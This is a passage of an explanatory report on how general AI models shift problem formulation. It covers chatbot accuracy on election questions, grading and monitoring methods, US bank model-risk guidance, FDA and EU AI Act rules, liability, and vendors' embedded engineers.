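*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a second test, which used different questions and a stricter standard. The researchers tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask, wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states, and compiled full answers from official sources before anyone marked the models' responses. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a third study, in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.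 The figures below are for English voting questions in the June test and election questions in the Forum AI study.

| Tester | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
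| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Each tester could report a low or a high rate from the same answers. In the June test, de la Fuente and colleagues describe only the 12 percent as potentially misleading. Yet their marking rules define an incomplete answer as one that a voter could follow and still have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline. The 29 percent is arguably more relevant to a voter. It is also likely higher than a national rate, because the researchers chose states partly for recent changes to their election rules.

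An error can also be defined as an answer that its cited sources don't support. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study, commissioned by The New York Times, that applied this test to Google's AI Overviews on general questions. Between 37 and 56 percent of answers failed, depending on the model. A true statement with a bad citation would also fail this test.

Testers also have to decide whether to include refusals in the total when they calculate an error rate. If a chatbot gets 100 questions, declines 14 and answers another 14 wrongly, its error rate is 14 percent of questions but 16 percent of answers. The choice matters more in Spanish, where Gardner reports that 32 percent of voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

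Comparisons between services may be more reliable than the rates. ChatGPT did better than Claude in the autumn test. In June, 89 percent of English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 64 percent from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But the June researchers asked each question only once, so a small gap between two models would mean little. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

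### Sampling what people ask

The companies that run general models have conversation logs that outsiders lack. They can use clustering software to group conversations with similar content, and an analyst can then look at the size of each group. Anthropic based its October estimate on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Such an analysis helps a company decide what to test by estimating the shares $w_k$ in the accuracy formula, but it doesn't provide the accuracies $a_k$.

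*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems of this kind from three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It cites a warning from the developers of Clio, a clustering tool, that patterns among one system's users may not apply to another's. Clio's developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A broad group called "voting" protects individuals better than a group for one county's judicial race, but may hide which race the model gets wrong.

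People can estimate accuracy by marking the answers to a random sample of real requests. At October's rate, though, a sample of 300 conversations would include only one or two about elections. Reviewers can instead sample 300 conversations from each group and weight the results by group size. Extremely rare cases are still hard to find. Anthropic estimated that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002 percent of conversations, so a random sample of 250,000 would contain about five.

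Logs are also hard to share. Rao and colleagues note that they may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent. The maker of a model may not know how another company's customers use it, and an employer has no record of what staff ask through personal accounts. An outside evaluator often has to guess the population of requests, as the voting researchers did with autocomplete.

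### Using models to mark the answers

Since people can't read millions of answers, companies have another model grade them, sometimes against a rubric or a reference answer. Even a good grader can give a badly wrong error rate when failures are rare. If 2 percent of answers are wrong and the grader judges 95 percent of both right and wrong answers correctly, it will report

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.8\%$$

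More than two-thirds of the reported failures would be good answers.

Checks on graders are often small. De la Fuente and colleagues had people, with a model's help, mark answers to ordinary voting questions, but left a model to classify responses to 600 leading questions built on false or misleading claims. People then checked 5 percent of these responses, or about 30, and judged the model to be between 92 and 100 percent accurate. Even if all 30 had been classified correctly, the model's error rate could have been nearly 10 percent. The study found that no chatbot affirmed the misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, but the grader could have made mistakes more often than that. Some of those mistakes may have confused one way of rejecting a claim with another, which would not affect the 4 percent figure.

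A company can use a few human marks to correct many model-made ones, a method called prediction-powered inference. Let $\hat{\ell}$ be the grader's mark and $\ell$ the human's, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With $N$ answers marked by the grader and a separate random sample of $n$ marked by both, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{\ell}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\ell_j - \hat{\ell}_j)$$

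For example, the grader might fail 8 percent of 10,000 answers. On the 200 that people also marked, the grader fails 9 percent and the people fail 12 percent. Adding this 3-point difference to the original 8 percent gives a corrected estimate of 11 percent.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this idea on a small model answering benchmark questions, which were made harder at a chosen moment. Adding model-made labels to a limited set of human labels raised the alarm significantly sooner, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. The questions all had agreed answers, but in an open service two human reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is a failure, and the correction can be no more reliable than their judgement.

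The grader can also drift. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an ordinary alarm based on the rolling average of a model's grades went off on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed. Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one when repeated 20 times on independent data. The paper proposes statistics designed for continuous checking, along with a fixed set of answers that people marked before monitoring began. The current grader re-marks these answers at regular intervals, and a growing gap between its marks and the human ones means that the grader has changed. But the fixed set can't show how well the grader handles kinds of request that first appeared later.

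### A test for one company's own use

An organization that deploys a general model can recover much of what Wang and colleagues describe by writing a test for its own use. For example, a county election office with a chatbot on its website could collect the questions residents ask by phone and email. Staff would write down what each answer must contain, including deadlines and exceptions, and decide which mistakes are serious. The office could then run all the questions several times whenever someone changes the prompt, the documents or the model.

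This repeats the work of problem formulation, for testing rather than training. It takes staff time, and the answers need updating whenever the law changes. The work is also hard to share between organisations. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that each use had its own way of calculating its measures, which kept their organisation from building common monitoring tools.

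The office's test would cover only questions someone had thought to include. Staff can add new ones from the logs, but a chatbot that also answers questions about parking permits needs a separate set for those, or a filter that rejects them. For a general assistant with no stated use, the list of test questions would never be complete.

### Fixed tests misled people too

Defenders of general models can fairly reply that the old error rates often measured the wrong thing precisely. Developers usually tested a narrow system on data held back from its training set. Wang and colleagues point out that such test data comes from the same pipeline as the training data. A faulty label therefore affects both the system's predictions and the answers used to check them, as it did with the health software and the first sepsis model.

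Tests of general models often come from a source separate from the training data. De la Fuente and colleagues compiled answers from state election authorities, so a mistake in a chatbot's training text would not automatically appear in the answer key. This advantage over a held-back sample can disappear if the questions and answers later enter a model's training data, or if the grader was trained on the same mistaken text as the model it grades.

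The best check in either case is evidence from outside the system's own data, such as the laboratory results that revealed the health software's bias. A hospital had to find such evidence for one outcome, while a chatbot operator needs it for every kind of request whose error rate it wants to state.

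## Stated purpose as the basis of regulation and accountability

Many rules for automated systems start from the system's declared use, which regulators call its intended purpose or intended use. If a bank declares that it uses a score to decide which credit card applicants to approve, an examiner knows which results to check. The manager who approved the score for that use has to answer for how it performs there. If staff start using the same score to set interest rates on car loans, the examiner can object that nobody tested it for that.

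A bank that gives its staff a general model could truthfully say that the model's purpose is to help them with their work. But that statement would give an examiner nothing to test, and almost nothing an employee did with the model would count as misuse.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, a letter on managing the risks of models. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the letter to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a panic, and too few people had been in a position to challenge them.

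Under SR 11-7, banks were to begin with a clear statement of a model's purpose and have objective experts challenge the result. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), this "effective challenge" depended on reviewers having the incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and the influence to get them fixed.

Validation had three parts. For a credit score, validators reviewing conceptual soundness could ask whether 90 days overdue was a sensible definition of a bad account. Outcomes analysis would compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and ongoing monitoring would repeat the checks as customers and the economy changed. The conceptual review mattered most for problem formulation because it gave someone outside the project a reason to question the target. If outcomes analysis had been the only check, the health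 software that predicted cost could have passed, because its predictions would only have been compared with actual costs.

According to Orrick, the letter also went into detail on how to verify computer code, analyse cases in which staff overrode a model, and separate validators from developers in reporting lines and pay. American Banker describes the result as named accountability, with an owner and an independent validator for each model. Although SR 11-7 was officially guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Banks complained that examiners applied it too rigidly, especially at small banks.

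### The April 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still states that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. The agencies warn that "Using a model beyond its intended purpose introduces additional uncertainty and risk." Even a sound model with accurate outputs can be risky if a bank misapplies it. Before extending a model to a new use, a bank should consider analysing that use and reviewing its controls.

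Purpose also affects how much scrutiny a model gets. The agencies judge whether a model is "material" by considering its purpose together with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. A model that helps a bank manage its financial risks normally gets more attention than one that picks recipients for a mailing.

In other respects SR 26-2 is looser. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the earlier threshold was $1 billion. The guidance puts less weight on validators' independence and is unenforceable. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for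 examining credit scoring models.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover.

Two large lenders might decide on the same kind of loan, one with a scorecard fitted by logistic regression and the other by asking a general model to rank the applications. Their applicants would face the same consequences, but only the scorecard falls within SR 26-2. The exclusion makes some sense for the guidance on building a model, since a lender that rents a general model didn't choose its training data or design. It makes less sense for the statement of purpose, because the second lender could write down about as easily as the first which decision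 the model informs and how it will check the results.

The head of the American Bankers Association thanked the agencies for the change and noted that the old guidance predated generative AI (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The American Banker article accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Its author expects examiners to ask about these systems anyway, and wants every bank to be able to name the person accountable for each agent it runs.

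### What the agencies have issued since

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that bank regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. The agencies had promised in April to publish a formal request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

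In September the agencies proposed new guidance on third parties, which matters because many banks get general models from other companies. A bank would remain liable under the proposal for what its service providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies are taking comments until December 16, and the final version will not be binding either, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

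State officials have gone further. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

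On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at the systems SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) calls these systems "super intelligence", its new term for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The first of the framework's six pillars is purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deploying a system a bank may document what the system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data it may read, which actions it may take and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework is a resource for examiners and sets no requirements for banks.

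The meaning of "purpose" has also changed slightly. A scorecard's purpose covers what the model estimates and which decision the estimate informs, whereas the OCC defines the purpose pillar by the actions a system or agent is allowed to take. Suppose a bank lets an agent read loan accounts and offer payment plans, but not change interest rates. An examiner can check the agent's records for forbidden actions, but the permissions don't define a good payment plan. The bank has to define one separately, before the testing and monitoring that the framework also covers.

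### Medical devices and their neighbours

Intended use has even more legal force in American medicine. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from labels, advertising, other statements and the product's design. When a device needs FDA review, the agency considers evidence for the stated use, so a company that wants to sell software that grades retinal images has to specify the disease and the patients.

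Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation in 2016. This software makes recommendations to health professionals, doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on these products. Among other changes, it said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

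General chatbots fit this arrangement badly because their makers can disclaim a medical purpose while people use them for medical questions. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a worried user might well ask it whether to go to hospital. The FDA can disregard a disclaimer, but it then has to use other evidence to show what the maker intended. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for that use.

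### Purposes and models in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both declared uses and general models. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

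The Act defines a general-purpose model without reference to any one use. As Wang and colleagues quote it, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

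Article 25 connects the two sets of duties. In Wang and colleagues' summary, a deployer who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes its provider. A change of purpose has this effect when it makes the system high-risk. If a bank sets up a general office assistant to assess loan applicants, the bank takes on the provider's duties for that system. The original provider then has to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, in which case the bank can be left with less help in meeting its duties. The Article is harder to apply when an analyst pastes fifty loan applications into the assistant one afternoon, because the bank may not know that the assistant's purpose has changed.

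The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Should rules target the model or its use?

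Wang and colleagues argue that general models are poor targets for regulation. Older systems for hiring, lending and screening tenants helped make decisions about people, so they raised similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules could address them. A general model can do the same jobs, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, where the concerns are unsuitable content, invented citations and security holes, respectively. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make each use risky.

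The remaining criteria are mostly technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. A threshold for computing power could miss a program that spreads misinformation but needs little computing power, and catch a harmless climate model. Companies can also design their models to avoid the threshold. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got crops with similar traits whose risks may be as great or greater.

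Confusing the two kinds of system can also produce rules that nobody can sensibly follow. A New Mexico bill defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, yet required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the characteristics used in a scorecard, but there is no comparable list for a general model.

Wang and colleagues propose instead to regulate applications and consequences, whatever the technology. The two lenders would then have the same duties. SR 26-2, by contrast, defines its scope by technology, but the guidance is unenforceable, so a lender would gain little by switching to a general model to escape it. The OCC's November framework is closer to this proposal. It lets banks classify systems by potential consequences, and notes that a simple rule-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated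 model that only drafts internal documents.

But a rule about uses works only if somebody knows what the uses are. The American Banker article asks whether banks have an auditable list of every AI tool their staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. Even a complete list wouldn't be enough, because staff may use the same assistant to correct a letter and to rank loan applicants. Banks are used to keeping inventories of models, but under regulation by use they would need an inventory of what people do with those models. They would have to infer the uses from logs or define them in advance by restricting the assistant.

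### Duties that only a model's maker can meet

Some risks also arise before anyone declares a use. A person who wants help making a biological weapon won't declare that purpose, and a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may act too late. Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology itself when rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think catastrophic risks can justify such rules, and suggest that requiring a filter against fake intimate images of real people might also be justified.

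Their position on testing is slightly awkward. They criticise a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, for requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could enable critical harm, because such a test doesn't account for how people will use the model. If they are right, rules against catastrophic misuse can't rely mainly on pre-release tests. The rules would also have to control access to the model, or to the laboratories and materials needed to make a weapon, which Wang and colleagues consider an important remaining barrier.

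A more everyday reason for putting duties on a model's maker is that deployers have limited access to the model. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or methodology behind a product, but they still recommend that banks validate the product. A lender can compare a rented model's rankings with later defaults, but it can't tell from outside whether the training data contained the test cases, or reliably detect every update. Only the maker can supply that information, and few companies make the leading models.

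Legal blame is hard to divide between the developer of a general model and the company that builds it into a service. Wang and colleagues explain that liability usually depends on whether harm was foreseeable, and that courts don't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes planned by phone. In American product law, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for a defective finished product unless the supplier was substantially involved in integrating the component. This rule works when an expert can still tell the component from the rest of the product. But once a company has further trained a general model and built it into a service, a court may have to reconstruct every modification to find which one contributed to the harm.

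These arguments support requiring makers to disclose information about their models and to limit the most dangerous uses. But a maker may still be unable to judge whether a model picks good borrowers, since each lender defines a good borrower differently. A lender that uses the model for this still has to define the task and test the model on it. The maker's disclosures would make that test more informative, so duties on makers can make rules about uses more effective.

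### What a harmed person could ask for

A lending model's stated purpose gave people refused loans in the United States mostly indirect protection. Examiners could ask for the model's documentation under SR 11-7, but the letter gave applicants no right to see it. Their right to a reason comes from Regulation B, which requires a lender that turns someone down to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

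A scorecard makes these reasons easy to calculate. One method accepted in the regulation's official commentary compares the applicant's points $p_j$ on each characteristic $j$ with the average $\bar{p}_j$ among people who scored at or just above the cut-off:

$$d_j = \bar{p}_j - p_j$$

Suppose an applicant got 15 points for the share of their credit limit in use, while those borderline applicants averaged 50. For the age of their accounts, the applicant got 30 points and the borderline average was 42. The gaps are 35 and 12 points, so the lender would list high balances first. The applicant could then check the balance, dispute an error or pay down the debt.

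The same right applies if the lender uses a general model. Morrison Foerster reports the OCC's view that the technology doesn't change a bank's legal obligations but may make an outcome harder to explain. The model can write a fluent reason, but it has no points to subtract, and the reason it writes may not be what determined the ranking. The lender could rerun the application 20 times with a lower balance. If the applicant's rank rose in 18 of those runs, that would be some evidence that the balance mattered. The lender would have to test other facts the same way before calling any of them a main reason.

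| Person | Stated purpose | Reason | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| US applicant refused using a scorecard | In the bank's files, for examiners | Specific main reasons, calculated from points | The lender |
| US applicant refused using a general model | Only if the bank chose to write one | Same right, but harder to satisfy accurately | The lender |
| EU applicant refused using a high-risk system | In the provider's documents | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The lender for its use, the provider for the system |
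| US patient harmed by an FDA-reviewed device | Usually public | No right to one under device law | Maker, clinic or both, depending on the fault |
| US user harmed by a general chatbot's advice | Often a disclaimer of medical use | Whatever the chatbot writes | Unsettled |

The European right to an explanation covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected requests the explanation from the deployer. The right applies only if the system counts as high-risk. If a lender never recorded its use of a general assistant, a loan applicant might therefore have to argue first that the assistant was used for a high-risk purpose.

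The chatbot user is in the weakest position. A lender that refuses a loan has made the decision and owes the borrower an answer. But a person who stayed at home with a severe asthma attack on a chatbot's advice made the final decision alone, using a product whose maker had disclaimed that use. To recover damages, that person would probably have to persuade a court that the maker should have foreseen the question.

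## Who formulates the problem now

A general model can rank fifty loan applications for a bank even if nobody there has defined "best". One view is that people are ceasing to formulate problems because the model infers the task from the request. The opposing view is that people still formulate them, but in different jobs and often at other companies.

The two views lead to different predictions. If people are dropping out of problem formulation, a company should be able to start using a capable model without much help from specialists, and to replace it with another at little cost. If the work has moved to other people, they should still be spending time on it. Both can be partly right, because the total work can shrink while what remains moves to other people.

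| Where part of the task gets its definition | Who decides | What they write down | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules and training rubrics | The provider's staff | Published principles, mostly private rubrics | Anyone for the principles, invited assessors for some of the rest |
| System prompt and harness | The deployer's engineers and managers | Prompts, code, permissions, sometimes tests | The deployer, and examiners who ask |
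| Engineers placed with a customer | The vendor's engineers and the customer's managers | Descriptions of workflows, links to data, tests | The customer, if its own staff understand them |
| The request | The user | A sentence or two, perhaps some saved preferences | The user, and whoever holds the logs |
| The model's own choices | No particular person | Sometimes a plan or a stated assumption | Whoever reads the record afterwards |

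### Rules from the model's maker

A provider decides how its model should behave across every kind of task. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. These documents cover general questions, such as whose instructions take priority when a company and its user disagree, but they don't define task-specific targets, such as what counts as a good borrower. Providers keep most of their training rubrics private, so outsiders can read that a model should be honest but can't check how graders scored a confident guess.

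A provider's rule can also change the answer to a task that someone else has defined. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that estimates the chance that a patient needs urgent care, under a safety rule that caps the estimate. If the cap is 60 percent, a patient whose true risk is 90 percent gets the same estimate as one whose risk is 60 percent. A clinic couldn't fix this with a better prompt, and might not know that the cap existed.

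Some outsiders are starting to examine AI models more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors study how models behave in general, so a hospital would still have to find out for itself which patients a model tends to put first.

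### Task knowledge in prompts and code

The company that deploys a model can define much more of the task. OpenAI tells customers that they decide which tools and data a workspace agent can use, which actions it can take and when it needs approval. Those settings cover the old choices about inputs, outputs and when a person should step in, but not the target or the test. If the company writes down the target and the test at all, it has to do so in the system prompt or a set of test cases.

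Companies that have changed models provide some evidence of how much task knowledge builds up around a model. Many have software that lets an engineer switch models by editing one line of code. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47 percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the application around it.

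Among respondents whose companies had swapped models, 70 percent said it took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model, and 36 percent said it took more than a month. Only 13 percent said it took almost no effort. For 45 percent, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

Switching to a new model can take weeks of work because the instructions written for the old one may not work as intended. Suppose a shop's support agent offers refunds too readily. An engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to offer a refund only when a customer asks twice, and the problem goes away. The shop's policy, which nobody has written down, is to refund faulty goods at once and resist other requests. The old model applied the added line loosely, but its replacement follows it exactly, so customers with faulty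 goods now have to ask twice.

The engineer then has to work out which lines of the prompt state what the shop wants and which correct a tendency of the old model. Glue code, the small programs that connect a model to other software, can mix the two in the same way. A filter that deletes any reply mentioning a delivery date might enforce a company policy, or it might exist because the old model kept making up dates.

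Narrow pipelines stored more of this knowledge in a form that people could reuse. A lender that replaces logistic regression with another method can train the new model on the same labelled accounts and test it on the same held-out sample. The labels may be wrong, but they don't depend on how the previous model behaved.

The survey results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, because the survey had no question about which parts of the application people had reworked. They may have spent some of the time on security reviews or on differences between providers' interfaces. The survey also had no comparison group of narrow systems, which can be slow to update too. And companies that expected a difficult swap may never have tried one.

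Marshall's interviews partly support this. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, says engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and a new model may act differently. In his experience, results now vary most with the harness and less with the choice of leading model. PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning (training a general model further on a company's own examples), partly because it has to repeat the process for each new model. A company can reuse its examples with a new model, but not the specialists' work on the old one.

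One remedy is to write the problem definition separately from the prompt and the code, as some software developers now do with coding agents. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both released in 2025, help a developer turn a request into written requirements and a plan before the agent writes the program. The developer can keep those requirements when the model changes. This brings back something like the first phase of CRISP-DM, with a model writing much of the draft. But a developer who approves the draft after a quick glance contributes little to the formulation, and the requirements may contain the model's guesses.

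### Less work in total

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, apply the relocation argument to whole organisations. They argue that complexity has moved from the user to infrastructure, compliance and specialist staff. One of their examples is Debrief, a tool for financial advisers at the bank Morgan Stanley. About forty seconds after a client meeting, an adviser gets a summary, a draft email and updated client records, which used to take thirty minutes to prepare. The adviser doesn't see the regulated data pipelines, the framework for managing model risk or the oversight group that the tool depends on.

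The paper draws on computer scientist Larry Tesler's principle from the 1980s that every system has some complexity that designers can shift but can't remove. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how many hours of work moved from one group to another. One of its examples suggests that some work can disappear. Bloomberg trained a model mainly on financial material, and it beat the more general GPT-3 on financial tasks. GPT-4, which didn't have that specialisation, later outperformed Bloomberg's model, so a bank using GPT-4 could skip a large training project.

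Suppose 1,000 companies would each have spent 100 days building a narrow system, for a total of 100,000 days. If a provider instead spends 10,000 days building a general model and each company spends 20 days adapting it, the total falls by 70 percent to 30,000 days. A third of the remaining work has moved from the companies to the provider.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, also supports relocation, though for a different kind of work. Rezaee asks whether language models can replace models with useful assumptions built into their structure. For example, engineers can build a model of molecules so that the order of the atoms in its input makes no difference. A language model that reads the same list as text may give different answers for different orders. In one experiment that Rezaee cites, researchers changed only how the text described a network's connections,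 and accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried text-based methods, found them insufficient and added back structural components. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated", although language models competed well when very few examples were available. Rezaee screened the papers alone, and a check against an independent rater showed only moderate agreement ($\kappa = 0.53$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

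These findings are about model structure, which is at most a small part of problem formulation. A chemist who adds a component for molecular structure still has to decide which property of the molecule is worth predicting. The review therefore shows that one kind of expertise has remained in use since general models arrived, but it doesn't establish who now defines the tasks.

### Engineers who work inside the customer's company

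Better evidence that people still define tasks comes from the hiring of forward-deployed engineers, technical staff whom a vendor places inside a customer's organisation. Job postings for these roles rose more than 800 percent between January and September 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI, Anthropic hire engineers who can code and communicate with customers* (2025). *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers all technical roles that help customers adopt AI. Over a year, these roles grew from 5 to 11 percent of open jobs at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI.

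Spending also rose. According to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026), four technology providers committed roughly $9 billion to this kind of work between May 4 and July 15, 2026. OpenAI's share was a new business, the Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion in initial investment and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from a firm it had agreed to buy.

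OpenAI (2026) says a typical project will start with engineers looking for where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders and operating teams will then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers will design, build and test systems for them that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and controls. This order is close to CRISP-DM's.

According to Forrester, a customer might need this help because much of a company's business logic is in spreadsheets, in how employees handle exceptions, and in the memories of people who have worked there for 15 years or more. An agent can't read most of it. Forrester says the engineer's real product is an encoded answer to how the company decides things, which is a fair description of problem formulation.

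Uber did similar work with its own staff, sending 30 engineers to work alongside people in finance, legal and human resources for two weeks at a time. Its chief technology officer believed that process diagrams and documentation weren't enough. The time needed to produce a financial pacing report fell from two days to 10 minutes, and the time needed to allocate capital across 150 cities fell from 15 hours to 30 minutes. These figures don't show whether Uber allocated its capital any better.

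None of this evidence measures how much time engineers spend defining tasks. Connecting databases takes time even when everyone agrees on the goal, and Denain and Hutcheson count adoption roles as part of sales. Vendors also gain by telling customers that they need more than a model. In July, OpenAI (2026) launched Presence, a product for deploying agents, and said that reliable agents require systems, evaluations and deployment expertise as well as a model. Still, companies would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on embedded engineers if a model could learn a customer's business from a short request.

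This arrangement gives a vendor influence over which problems a customer works on. An engineer whose employer sells access to a model may be slow to suggest that a few if-then rules would be enough. Customers can review the engineers' choices, but Forrester warns that leaving a platform gets harder as workflows and institutional knowledge build up around it. A customer that keeps its own copy of the definitions and test cases can at least compare another vendor's system with its current one.

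### How much a request can convey

Most people who use a general model have no engineer to help, so their own words are the only part of the formulation written for their case. Mguni and colleagues treat a prompt as a channel with limited capacity and ask what gets lost. In one example, a patient's pain has a true severity $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the patient reports it on a ten-point scale:

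$$C = \min\{10,\ 1 + \lfloor 10\theta \rfloor\}$$

Severities of 0.41 and 0.49 are both reported as 5. If all severities reported as 5 are equally likely, the best guess for a model that sees only the report is 0.45, which is off by 0.025 on average. A larger model or more training data can't reduce this error, because both patients have the same report. Mguni and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any set of tasks that carries more information than the channel can transmit.

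An error of 0.025 would rarely matter, and a patient can give more than one number. The minimum error in the proof depends on the information the model receives, so follow-up questions, photographs or medical records can reduce it. But the British medical experiment showed that people don't always convey as much as they could.

Users can reread a request, but it is hard for them to spot what they never wrote down. An employer that reviews chat logs has the same difficulty. It can see that an analyst asked for the "best" applicants, but not what the analyst meant by "best".

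### Choosing steps, problems and measures of success

A model has to fill in whatever people leave undefined, and its responsibility depends on what kind of choice it makes. It might choose the steps within a problem, such as reading a bank's late-payment records before its account balances. It might choose the problem itself, by deciding that the bank should look into why borrowers leave. Or it might choose what counts as success, by deciding that keeping borrowers matters more than avoiding defaults.

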